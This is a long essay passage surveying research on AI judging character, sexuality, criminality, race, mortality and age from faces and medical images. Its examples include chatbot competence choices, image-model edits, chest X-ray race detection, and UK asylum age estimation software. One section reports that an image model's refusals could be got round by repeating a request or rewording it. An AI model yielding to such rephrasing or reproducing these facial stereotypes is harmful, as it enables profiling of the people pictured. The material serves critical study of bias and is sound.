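CLIP, an early vision-language model, shows how this can happen. Developers train such a model on pictures from the web and their accompanying text. The model turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the model until a picture's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. If people write "ruthless" under some kinds of face more often than others, the model will associate the word with those faces, whether or not the people in the pictures were ruthless.

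*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) compared several CLIP models with people's ratings of faces. The models matched these ratings most closely on visible traits such as age, gender and happiness. Models trained on LAION-2B, the largest dataset, came closer to human impressions on most attributes than the others, so more data apparently made the models better at reproducing people's prejudices.

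### Choosing between two faces

In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026), Lehr, Lothe and Banaji tested four chatbot models in 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. In each trial, they showed a model two faces and told it to choose one. Nearly all the faces were computer-generated. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate many faces, worked out which features made a face look competent or trustworthy, and produced versions of the same face with more or less of those features. Lehr and colleagues paired versions that were two, four or six standard deviations apart and counted how often the model chose the face that people would usually rate higher.

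OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the expected face as more competent in 87.8 per cent of 600 trials. The rate was 98 per cent for the most different pairs of faces and 70 per cent for the most similar. The model chose the expected face as more trustworthy 72.7 per cent of the time. That rate was 97 per cent for the most different pairs and 53 per cent, about chance, for the most similar.

Lehr and colleagues express the size of the effect as an odds ratio, which here compares the odds of the expected choice with the even odds of a coin toss. For competence it was

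0.878 ÷ 0.122 = 7.2

They call a ratio above 4 large and one between 2.5 and 4 medium. The ratio for trustworthiness was 2.7.

They also asked GPT-4o which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking, or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face in 68.7 per cent of trials, an odds ratio of 2.2. In another experiment, it advised on whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to invest in and who should manage a retirement portfolio. Lehr and colleagues repeated this experiment and the one on competence with three newer models:

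| Model | Competence: expected choice | Odds ratio | Decisions: expected choice | Odds ratio | Decisions, most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 7.2 | 75.2% | 3.0 | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 16.6 | 97.0% | 32.8 | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 22.1 | 87.0% | 6.7 | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 8.1 | 89.4% | 8.4 | 69.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as biased as GPT-4o when judging competence, but all three newer models were more biased than GPT-4o when giving advice. Lehr and colleagues suspect that the bias grows as models advance. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 are the only two models in the study from the same company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so users today may get different results.

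The models probably had not memorised the faces. GPT-4o could not identify them or the research they came from, and memorisation would not explain why it did worse on similar pairs. When asked which monkey was more trustworthy, it also chose ones people had rated as nice over ones they had rated as mean 66 per cent of the time. But all 150 trials used the same ten monkey pictures, so one or two odd pictures could have greatly affected the result.

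### Are the models more biased than people?

GPT-4o chose the expected face as more competent 88 per cent of the time, while Lehr and colleagues estimated from earlier ratings that people would do so about 63 per cent of the time. When they had GPT-4o rate faces on a nine-point scale, the features that make a face look competent explained 81 per cent of the variation in its ratings, compared with less than 4 per cent in people's ratings.

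This could mean that the model has a stronger bias, or only that it is more consistent. People disagree about faces, which adds variation unrelated to the features being studied. Asking one model the same question fifty times adds much less of this variation. Lehr and colleagues accept that they can't yet separate these explanations, and call the comparison a demonstration.

Consistency could do harm by itself, though. An applicant whose face one recruiter dislikes may impress another with different prejudices, but if ten recruiters all consult the same chatbot, the applicant could meet the same prejudice ten times.

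The bias might also lead indirectly to sex discrimination, because faces that people rate as more competent also look more masculine. Earlier research found that GPT-4o did not favour men for male-dominated jobs when giving hiring advice. But training a model not to prefer men would not necessarily stop it from preferring masculine-looking faces.

### Looking competent and being competent

Ratings can confirm a chatbot's claim that "most people would find the face on the left more competent," because the claim is about people's impressions. If the chatbot instead answers "the person on the left is more competent," it is making a claim about that person. Such a claim could not be true in Lehr and colleagues' main experiments, because the faces did not belong to real people.

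Kramer (2025), a psychologist at the University of Lincoln, tested claims of the first kind by showing ChatGPT pairs of real people's photographs and comparing its choices with human ratings of attractiveness, dominance and trustworthiness. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, the photographs were not publicly available online, so the model was unlikely to have trained on them. Kramer found agreement between ChatGPT's choices and the human ratings, which is useful to psychologists studying first impressions but is not evidence that the impressions are true.

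In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined face recognition software with numbers from a general vision-language model to predict which of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types people would assign to someone. They hope robots could use the prediction to decide how to begin a conversation. The program got the type right for 57 of 216 people, compared with 48 for the best of seven programs without the vision-language model. Random guessing would get about 14 right.

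Chen and colleagues call what they predict "apparent personality", meaning a first impression based only on the face. But their labels came from votes on a personality website, and their pictures came mostly from collections of celebrity photographs. Voters who had seen an actor's films and interviews were not judging only his face, so the labels may measure his reputation rather than his personality or a first impression.

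Lehr and colleagues told the models to choose one face and to rely on instinct when uncertain, which also makes it hard to tell which kind of claim a model was making. A model might have answered the question "which looks more competent?" because it had no other way to obey. The experiments are good evidence that the models contain these associations, but weaker evidence that a chatbot would volunteer such a judgement, or that a face would outweigh a CV when the model had both. Lehr and colleagues had also dropped any crime questions that GPT-4o would not answer in a pilot, so the 68.7 per cent figure does not measure how often it refuses to link faces to crimes.

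### Making a face "look gay"

Developers train models to refuse some requests. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested whether OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image (GPT and Gemini below) would refuse to judge sexual orientation from faces. Using 150 pictures of AI-generated faces, they asked whether the person was gay or straight, and both models consistently refused. When they showed two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92 per cent of the time and GPT 91 per cent.

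They then asked the models to edit 1,002 AI-generated faces. They made eight requests for each face, asking for the person to look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian and either gay or straight. In a pilot, the models had sometimes added rainbow pins or a same-sex partner, so they told the models not to add symbols or extra people.

Gemini refused five of the 8,016 requests. GPT refused about 24 per cent, even though Datta and colleagues gave each request up to five tries. GPT refused more often when the request included "gay" than "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or white ones. It sometimes refused a request and then complied with an identical one, so a user could get round some refusals by asking again.

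### The separability test

A model could in theory comply harmlessly by returning "gay" and "straight" pictures that did not differ systematically. Datta and colleagues checked for this with a separability test. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of edited pictures apart, then tested it on equal numbers of new pictures from each set. If the sets do not differ systematically, the classifier will be right about half the time. Accuracy well above 50 per cent means that the model's edits differed systematically between the two requests.

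As a control, they also split the "gay" pictures at random into two halves and trained a classifier to tell the halves apart, and did the same with the "straight" pictures. A high score here would have revealed a fault in the test. They used two standard types of classifier, which gave these accuracies:

| Pictures compared | Edited by Gemini | Edited by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Straight and straight | 50–52% | 51% |
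| Gay and gay | 50–53% | 50–52% |
| Straight and gay | 83–84% | 87–88% |

Cropping the pictures to the face left the accuracy at 85 per cent, so backgrounds do not explain the result. Expression explains part of it. The two sets differed in mouth width and openness, and accuracy fell to 72 per cent among pictures with fairly neutral mouths. Datta and colleagues also traced how much a classifier relied on each part of the picture. Hair accounted for nearly half of that reliance in female faces and about a quarter in male faces, which fits the stereotype that lesbians have short hair.

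The test can't show whether the edited faces resemble those of actual gay people, because these classifiers learned only how two models respond to the words "gay" and "straight". Wang and Kosinski's classifier, by contrast, learned from pictures that gay and straight people had posted of themselves. The result is also less surprising than it may sound, because there is no correct picture of a face that "looks gay", and a model that complies has little to draw on except stereotypes.

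The stereotypes also appeared in text. Datta and colleagues gave the edited pictures back to the models without mentioning the edits and asked for short character sketches. The sketches of "gay" faces mentioned fashion and theatre more often, and those of "straight" faces mentioned sports such as soccer more often.

Datta and colleagues call this a route to indirect profiling, which goes further than their evidence, because the user chose the orientation and nobody learned anything about a real person. To profile people this way, someone would have to train a classifier on the edited pictures and run it on photographs of real people. Datta and colleagues did not try this, and had good ethical reasons not to.

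### Faces with a criminal record

Datta and colleagues also asked the models to make people look as though they did or did not have a criminal record. With their first wording, a classifier told the two sets of pictures apart about 97 per cent of the time. But the editing model had often given the "criminals" mugshot backgrounds and police placards. Hashemi and Hall had also reported 97 per cent accuracy with a classifier that may have learned to recognise mugshots.

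They then ruled out placards, text and mugshots, and added another version in which the person was a character in a thriller. The classifier told the pictures apart 86 to 87 per cent of the time for GPT and 71 to 77 per cent for Gemini, with wide margins of error. Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, refused none of the requests, but the classifier could tell its "criminal" and "innocent" faces apart only 54 to 61 per cent of the time. Its "gay" and "straight" faces were as distinct as the other models'. Evidently, not every image model produces a stereotyped criminal face of the kind Lombroso described.

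Refusals depended heavily on the wording. With the first wording, GPT refused 79 per cent of requests to make someone look Black with a criminal record, compared with 17 per cent of requests to make someone look Black without one. With the later wordings, both models complied more than 97 per cent of the time. The later requests were just as objectionable, but the resulting images no longer had the obvious signs of a police photograph.

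Datta and colleagues conclude that refusal alone is not enough, and may act as a "fig leaf". That seems right for stereotypes, which the models reproduced in edits and stories. Refusal still has some value against profiling, because a police officer who uploads a stranger's photograph and asks whether the stranger is gay should not get an answer. Both models did fairly well at refusing requests of this kind.

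Their main tests ran from December 2025 to early January 2026. Partial repeats as late as August gave similar results, though in March the web version of OpenAI's chatbot was already refusing the edits. OpenAI has since released a newer image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes the model's filters, which check both the written request and any uploaded picture before the model generates an image. It identifies more convincing deepfakes as the new danger. The filters could also block requests to make a face look gay, if OpenAI has set them to do so.

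### What developers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to classify people by their personal traits or biometric data, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". They also forbid using only personal traits or profiling to predict that someone will commit a crime. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using body data to infer race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. It also bans using Anthropic's models to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids using biometrics without legally required consent, but has no specific clause on inferring sensitive traits.

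Some of these rules do not cover judgements of competence. Anthropic's list of forbidden inferences does not include competence, and a customer may use its models to rank job applicants if a qualified person reviews the ranking and the applicants know that AI was involved. Google likewise asks for human supervision of automated decisions about employment. Human review is a weak remedy for this bias because the reviewer has it too. A manager looking at the same two photographs will probably find the model's choice sensible. Lehr and colleagues suggest keeping facial images out of high-stakes AI decisions altogether, which would be simpler and safer.

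A rule for customers doesn't by itself stop a model from answering, so developers also test the models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1*, the safety document for a successor to GPT-5, reports how often the model avoided unsafe output when given disallowed combinations of text and images. Because such a test starts from requests the developer already considers forbidden, it could easily miss an ordinary question about whom to hire, with two photographs attached.

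Outside researchers found the problems described here, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's current rules allow such work. The policy permits research and model evaluation within its limits, but it also bars customers from "unsolicited safety testing."

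## Race detected in X-rays and survival predicted from patients' faces

Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to infer race from body data, but such a rule is written for cases where somebody asks for the inference. A model trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays might learn to recognise race without anyone intending it. Most radiologists thought this almost impossible, because they can't see a patient's race in an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested this belief in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* by training neural networks on American scans labelled with patients' self-reported race.

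These are the results for identifying Black patients. The chest X-ray models classified patients as Asian, Black or white, while the others classified them only as Black or white.

| Images | Patients | AUC, same collection | AUC, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC (Boston) | 53,073 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert (Stanford) | 65,400 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, Emory (Atlanta) | 90,518 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
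| Chest CT scans, lung cancer trial | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms, Emory | 27,160 | 0.81 | none given |
| Neck X-rays, Emory | 997 | 0.91–0.92 | none given |
| Hand X-rays | 691 | 0.87 or 0.91 (the article gives both) | none given |

The last column matters most because a model that relied on a quirk of one hospital, like the white backdrops in the example of the lawyers, should have failed on another hospital's images. But these models lost very little accuracy. An earlier team got an AUC of only 0.66, but it had just 1,296 chest X-rays to work with.

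### What the models might be seeing

Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations by trying to predict race from a suspected cause alone, and by checking whether the image models still worked when they held that cause constant or removed it.

Body size explained little of the models' ability to recognise race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, while the image models reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar build. Breast density alone gave an AUC of 0.54. Black Americans have denser bones on average, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray, so the researchers removed the brightest parts of the chest images. The AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95, although they concede that some bone may have remained. Patients' diagnoses predicted race with an AUC of 0.61 at most, and the models recognised race just as well in patients whose X-rays showed no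 disease. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65.

When the team trained a model on a set of X-rays with diseases equally distributed, the AUC fell to 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could account for some of the drop, but disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

The researchers then degraded the images. With the MIMIC X-rays, the AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and the models still did better than chance at four by four. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. With only one ninth of the image, the models usually did almost as well as with all of it. The researchers also filtered out broad shapes, leaving only fine texture. Models trained on these images could still recognise race even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images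 were X-rays.

This pattern could come from something that affects the whole image, such as how a hospital takes and processes its X-rays, but not from a difference confined to one place, such as the shape of a rib. Overall brightness can't explain it, because it predicted race no better than chance. Gichoya and colleagues also found that models could still predict race when trained on images from one machine or one hospital site, and concluded that local practices were not responsible.

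In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), William Lotter studied two popular collections of chest X-rays. He found that technical settings, such as the image's contrast and how much of the body it covers, influenced what the models predicted about race, partly because these settings were unevenly spread across racial groups in the hospitals' records. So some of the signal the models use comes from how staff took the X-rays rather than from patients' bodies, though Lotter's results don't show that all of it does.

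Heart ultrasound, unlike X-rays, may contain almost no information about race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, including at a second institution. They predicted race much less well, and those predictions did not transfer. The researchers think the models mostly recognised confounding factors that differ between racial groups in large hospital populations. They note that standard ultrasound measurements of the heart hardly vary by race, whereas the heart is known to change with age.

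### Why this does not make race a biological division

Like the programs that estimate ancestry from skulls, the models were predicting a social label, in this case the race recorded on a hospital form. An AUC of 0.98 is therefore not proof that races are natural kinds, an idea that American physical anthropologists rejected in their 2019 statement. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, formed by how people see themselves and how others see them, and they note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them.

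If dentists in two countries used different filling materials, a model could tell from a dental X-ray which country someone grew up in, perhaps without error. Its accuracy wouldn't show that the two nationalities were biological types. High accuracy shows that the label correlates with something in the image, which might be inherited or might come from work, diet, medical care or the X-ray machine.

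The racial categories also came from outside the images. The researchers kept three groups: Asian, Black and white. They left out Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded them differently, and Native American patients because there were too few.

### Deleting the race column

Hospitals and developers have often hoped to make a model fair by withholding race from it. Suppose a model calculates a patient's risk as f(x, r), where x is the X-ray and r is the race in the records. The hospital deletes r and trains a new model on X-rays alone. That model can still calculate

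f(x, r̂(x))

where r̂(x) is a guess at race made from the image. If the guess is as good as the ones in the table above, deleting the column has changed very little.

The model doesn't have to use race, but training will favor this whenever race helps to predict the label. If doctors in the past missed more disease in Black patients, a model trained on their diagnoses will score better by marking Black patients healthy more often. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than white men. They doubt that anyone can remove race from medical images, because models could still detect it after the images were cropped, filtered or had noise added. Deleting the race column also removes data that auditors need to look for the problem, so Gichoya and colleagues want image collections to include self-reported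 race.

Their article goes too far, however, when it states that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. The models in their experiments were trained to predict race, so the results don't show whether a model trained to find pneumonia also learns to detect race, or uses it.

### How an auditor probes for race

An auditor can test the first of these by probing the pneumonia model:

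1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in it changes during the test.
2. Run X-rays through it from patients whose self-reported race is known, and save the list of numbers that the model computes for each image just before its diagnosis.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict race from those numbers alone.
4. Measure its AUC on other patients, and compare it with the same probe on a network that never learned to diagnose anything.

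The comparison in the last step guards against treating information that almost any network would pass along from the image as specific to the pneumonia model.

A high AUC shows that the information is present, but the model need not use it. Take a very small model with two internal numbers. The first, a, measures a shadow on the lung, and the second, b, happens to differ sharply between Black and white patients. If the model's score for pneumonia is

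s = 2a + 0b

the probe will find race in b almost perfectly, yet b has no effect on anybody's diagnosis. If the score is s = 2a − 0.5b, two patients with identical lungs can get different results. The probe gives the same answer in both cases. It can also fail in the other direction, because a simple classifier may miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

Ben Glocker and colleagues made the same point about real chest X-ray models in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), concluding that this kind of probe can't establish on its own whether a model uses the information it contains. They also found that some of the gap in error rates between groups disappeared when they resampled the test patients to correct for differences in the groups' make-up and in how common disease was. Without that correction, an auditor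 could blame the model for a gap caused by different rates of disease.

To test whether a model uses race, researchers have to change the information about race and see how the diagnoses change. In the toy model, this means altering b. In a real model, the numbers that carry race may also carry age or disease, so removing them can make the diagnosis worse even if the model doesn't use race. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues compared many models they had trained on X-rays, skin images and eye images. They concluded that diagnostic models use demographic shortcuts. Correcting for these shortcuts closed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but it did not work reliably at new hospitals. The fairest models there were often those that encoded the least demographic information. Lotter reduced the known tendency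 of models to miss disease in some groups by adjusting for the X-ray settings, without using patients' race.

These later studies support the worry in Gichoya and colleagues' article more strongly than the article's own experiments did. They also suggest that a hospital can't rely on a developer's test and has to check error rates on its own patients.

### Predicting death from a photograph

People can see clues to race in a photograph of a face. Two studies published in late 2026 use such photographs to predict how soon a patient will die.

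The American study began as a preprint by Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, and appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026. It covers about 38,000 people who had radiotherapy, nearly all for cancer, at a Harvard-affiliated hospital and its local clinics. The researchers first trained a general model on more than 40 million face pictures from the web, without health data, by hiding three quarters of each picture and having the model fill in the hidden part. They then trained it on photographs of about 34,000 patients, taken for their treatment, and compared the patients in pairs. In each pair, one patient had died and the other was known to have lived longer, and the researchers trained the model to give the first a higher score. Comparing pairs let them include patients who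 were still alive when the records ended.

They tested the model on 3,820 other patients. According to 虎嗅网's *看面相断生死，AI居然真做到了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the published version, 64 of the 122 patients with the highest scores died within 90 days, as did 20 of the 975 with the lowest. The remaining patients, more than two-thirds of the total, had scores in between. In the preprint, the model correctly predicted which of two patients would die first in 72 per cent of pairs.

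The Danish study, published in *Nature Communications* in November, used photographs of 27,660 emergency patients at Herlev hospital near Copenhagen, where staff sometimes photograph patients to avoid mixing them up. *AI开始给人“看相”，还能预卜生死* (老孙去也, 2026), a commentary on both studies, reports that the model predicted death within three days with an AUC of 0.80 and death within thirty days with an AUC of 0.77. The department usually uses an early warning score based on breathing, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure and alertness. According to 凤凰网's *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026), senior researcher Morten Scheibye-Knudsen told reporters that the model was 34 per cent better than this score at predicting early death.

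Both studies use a far better label than the labels behind criminality or personality scores. The date of a death is on record, and whoever records it doesn't need to see the photograph or form an opinion of the patient. Anyone with the records can count the mistakes. Of the 122 Americans with the highest scores, for example, 58 were alive after 90 days.

The label would become less trustworthy if hospitals started using the scores. A doctor who saw a high score might offer less aggressive treatment, the patient might then die sooner, and the death would count as evidence that the prediction was correct.

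The scores also rank patients, though some coverage implied that they do more. 凤凰网 reported that the Danish model could estimate when a patient might die. McRae (2026), in *A photograph of your face could hide clues of an early death*, more accurately describes it as ranking people by imminent risk.

### What a doctor would gain

Doctors have long looked for signs of illness in patients' faces. The sunken eyes and drawn features of a dying patient are called the Hippocratic face, after the Greek physician Hippocrates. The American model relied mostly on the area under the eyes and around the bridge of the nose. To be useful, it would have to add to what a doctor already knows.

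The preprint offers some evidence that the face score adds to what is already in a patient's file. Patients in the top quarter of the score range died at 8.7 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, cancer site, type of radiotherapy and whether the treatment was meant to cure, the ratio fell to 3.2. So the file already contained much of the information in the score, but not all of it. The aim of the treatment partly reflects a doctor's expectations, which makes the remaining ratio more impressive. The link was weaker in 4,892 Dutch patients, where each rise of 0.1 in the score went with a 9 per cent higher death rate, against 17 per cent in the American test group. The Dutch group excluded people whose cancer had spread, so it contained fewer patients who looked close to death, and the two adjustments were not identical.

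Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, calls the statistical link convincing in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study testing an AI tool using a face photograph*. He objects that the study did not measure doctors' assessments of their patients' general health and fitness, so it can't show that the photograph adds anything to those assessments. For example, a thin oxygen tube under the nose would greatly help a model predict survival, but the doctor who ordered the tube would already know about it. The team discarded photographs in which a mask or sunglasses hid much of the face, but this would not necessarily have excluded photographs showing a tube.

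The Danish team did compare its model with an early warning score that hospitals use. Among patients whom the score had rated as low risk, the model picked out a group whose risk of death was more than 13 times higher. This is the most promising result in either study, because staff might otherwise leave these patients waiting. But 13 times a small risk can still be small. If one low-risk patient in 300 dies, about 4 per cent of the flagged group would die, and 24 of every 25 alarms would be for patients who were going to survive. A nurse who has seen the patient may also have information that the warning score leaves out.

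The timing of the photographs is also a problem. 老孙去也 points out that, according to the Danish preprint, staff may have taken some of them up to thirty days after admission. A nurse deciding whom to treat first would not have a picture taken after a week of decline.

Neither team has shown that patients do better when doctors see the scores. That would take a trial in which some doctors receive them and others don't. Until then a hospital can't know whether the extra tests and monitoring would save lives or mainly create work.

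Rice (2026) reports in *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death* that the public can already try one of the American tools with a selfie. The team's other model estimates how old a face looks. Smiling moved its estimate by more than two years on average, whether up or down, and so did a change of lighting. The preprint called the model robust because the average increase was only 0.8 years for smiling and 0.6 for lighting. Those averages were small because increases in some people cancelled out decreases in others. The larger shifts matter when tracking a patient's ageing from one picture to the next. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the work, the same team has found that cancer patients whose faces aged faster between two photographs tended to die sooner. That study had 2,279 patients, enough for random shifts of a couple of years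 to average out, but they don't average out when one person compares two selfies.

### Results by ethnic group

The American test group was 87.6 per cent white, 4.9 per cent Black and 3.1 per cent Asian, which means fewer than 200 Black patients and about 120 Asian ones. For each rise of 0.1 in the survival score, the preprint gives these increases in the death rate, after adjustment:

| Group | Increase | 95 per cent confidence interval |
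|---|---|---|
| White | 18% | 15% to 21% |
| Black | 27% | 14% to 42% |
| Asian | 29% | 14% to 47% |
| Hispanic | 435% | −7% to 2,973% |

The score predicted survival in the first three groups, and the intervals overlap, so there is no sign that it worked worse for Black or Asian patients. The figure for Hispanic patients is too uncertain to interpret. The facial-age model did less well. Bober notes that in the published version, its estimates were not significantly linked to survival for Black patients after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

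These ratios show whether higher scores go with earlier deaths within each group, but not whether the same score means the same risk in every group, which a doctor using a single cut-off would need to know. For example, the preprint gives a typical score of 0.357 for women and 0.214 for men, although the men in the test group died at a higher rate. Either the two numbers are swapped, or a score of 0.3 means a different risk for each sex.

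The main concern with the Danish model is its use of skin colour and complexion, alongside the eyes, nose and mouth. Doctors find pallor or a bluish tinge harder to see on dark skin. The patients' median age was 73, and Danes of that age are overwhelmingly of European descent. The AUC for the whole sample would barely change if the model failed on patients of other descent, so a hospital with a more mixed population would have to test it again on its own patients.

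## Facial age estimation of asylum seekers in the United Kingdom

Records can establish a person's age, but many people who seek asylum in the United Kingdom arrive without any. When someone claims to be under 18 and an immigration officer doubts it, the officer has to make an initial age decision, often just after the person has crossed the Channel in a small boat. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, plans to give officers software that estimates age from a photograph of the face.

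The decision determines whether a person enters the asylum system for children or the one for adults. Local councils have a duty to house children, and a responsible adult attends a child's asylum interview. Someone officers class as an adult goes to adult accommodation, may have to share a room with strangers, and can be detained. Jha (2026) writes in *Classified Before Heard* that there is no right of appeal, so a teenager can challenge the decision only through judicial review. Wrongly classing an adult as a child also matters, because that adult may live or go to school with children.

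### Judging age by appearance

Officers may treat a person with no valid documents as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that his appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" he is "significantly over 18". If they doubt his claimed age but don't reach that conclusion, they must treat him as a child and send him to a local authority, where social workers often carry out a longer assessment. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide to the new plans, calls this giving the benefit of the doubt. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 2021, and held that people should challenge mistaken decisions individually.

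Officers still class many children as adults, although the written rule strongly favours the child. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that officers assessed 1,885 people as adults between July and December 2025, and that later assessments found 326 of them (17 per cent) were children. Another 377 people were still waiting for an answer.

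The 17 per cent figure probably understates the error rate, because it treats a decision as correct if nobody had reassessed it. More than half of the 1,885 people went on to a full assessment, and assessors had finished between about 570 and 1,500 of these cases. Children therefore made up between 22 and 58 per cent of the finished cases. That range may overstate the error rate for the whole group, because people who are under 18 have more reason to seek a second assessment.

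The Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined a sample of 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities had reassessed 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and, according to Jha, found that 22 were children. These findings call for the same caution, because social workers usually have no birth certificate to go by either. Their reassessments are also judgements, though better informed ones.

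### The case for software

In July 2025, the government announced that it had chosen facial age estimation. *Age assessment checks* (2025), a Home Office statement to Parliament, called it the "most cost-effective option". Ministers had also considered bone X-rays and MRI scans, which are slower and more expensive and require medical supervision. An officer who was unsure about someone's age could compare their judgement with the software's estimate within seconds. The Home Office says officers will still make every decision and won't use the software on anyone they already accept as a child.

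Ministers have used less neutral language in public. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, quotes a November 2025 press release saying that AI would "root out illegal migrants gaming the system by posing as children".

In May 2026 the Home Office chose Cognitec Systems, a face recognition company in Dresden, to supply the software. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* reports that the contract is worth £322,000. Ministers had hoped to have the system fully in place during 2026, but the Home Office is testing it throughout that year and wants to introduce it at the border in 2027. That timetable still stood in early November.

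The best argument for giving officers a second opinion is that they already make errors, but a second opinion helps only if it is more accurate than their own or wrong in different cases. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, warns that hunger, illness, trauma and long journeys can change how a teenager looks, according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*. An officer and the software might both estimate an exhausted 16-year-old's age as 20 for the same reason. The software's estimate would then make the officer more confident without adding new evidence.

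To find out whether the software is an improvement, the Home Office would need to have officers and software assess the ages of the same people, and then compare both sets of results with reliable ages.

### The leaked test of seven algorithms

The Home Office had tested the technology before announcing it. When journalists requested the results under freedom of information law, officials refused, saying they needed a "safe space" to debate the issue. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation published in June 2026 with WIRED and The Independent, drew on a leaked copy of the internal report, dated April 2025.

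The Home Office ran seven companies' algorithms on 2.5 million images. It mainly discussed the results of the best-performing supplier, which may or may not have been Cognitec. That supplier's software tended to overestimate teenagers' ages, and on average it estimated that 17-year-olds were over 18. It was less accurate on female faces than on male ones. For men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was double that for other groups. For girls from the region, the average error was 4.6 years, enough to put a 14-year-old's estimated age above 18.

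Biometric Update describes the 4.6 years as a mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and actual age in either direction. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many of the girls the software would have classed as adults. But the software generally overestimated teenagers' ages, so many of the errors were probably overestimates, which are harmful because they can lead to children being classed as adults. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group of asylum seekers whose ages officials questioned in 2025.

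The size of the test is less reassuring because most of the images were visa and residence permit photographs, whose subjects had documents and could sit for a decent picture. Only about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when officers would use the software. The Home Office found these photographs "routinely worse" than pictures of the same people taken months later, and it couldn't tell whether the poor estimates came from the photographs or from the state people were in when they arrived. It could separate these causes by photographing new arrivals twice on the same day, once with the usual camera and once under good lighting.

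### What the American data show

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the best-known tests of this software. It uses about 11 million official photographs of people whose ages are on record. Lighthouse Reports analysed NIST's results for a version of Cognitec's algorithm that the company submitted on 30 April 2026.

In NIST's tests, this version estimated that more than two-thirds of the 16-year-olds in photographs from US border crossings were 18 or over. It did the same for more than a third of those in photographs from immigration offices. According to NIST (2026), immigration officers take the border photographs with a webcam, often with poor lighting and the head at an angle, while the office photographs have a plain background and a standard pose. British border photographs are probably more like the US border photographs. Better cameras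 and lighting might prevent many mistakes, but the software would still make some on good photographs.

If more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds get an estimate of at least 18, the typical estimate in that set is at least two years too high. The error varies with the type of photograph and with where people were born, so Cognitec could not correct it for everyone by subtracting the same number of years. In the NIST data, the software classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. A correction that suited Eastern Europeans would leave many West Africans' estimates too high.

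These two regions show how much the error can vary, but they are not the most useful comparison for the Home Office, because Europeans made up less than 2 per cent of the asylum seekers whose ages officials assessed in 2025. Many of the children in British age disputes come from Afghanistan, Sudan and Eritrea. NIST groups Afghanistan with South Asia and Sudan with East Africa, and does not include Eritrea in its list of countries.

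The photographs also affect which sex is wrongly classed as adult more often. Cognitec's software made this error more often with boys in the border pictures, but more often with girls in the office pictures. A test on good photographs could therefore mislead the Home Office about which sex is more likely to be misclassified.

### Raising the threshold

A common way to allow for error is to set a threshold, called a challenge age, above the legal limit. Shops and websites that may sell only to people over 18 often use 25, and customers whom the software estimates to be younger than that have to prove their age in another way.

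Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a NIST report that they have since updated, give detailed results for an earlier version of Cognitec's software. These are the shares of people whose estimated age reached two thresholds in the good-quality office photographs, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth:

| Actual age | Estimated at 25 or over | Estimated at 28 or over |
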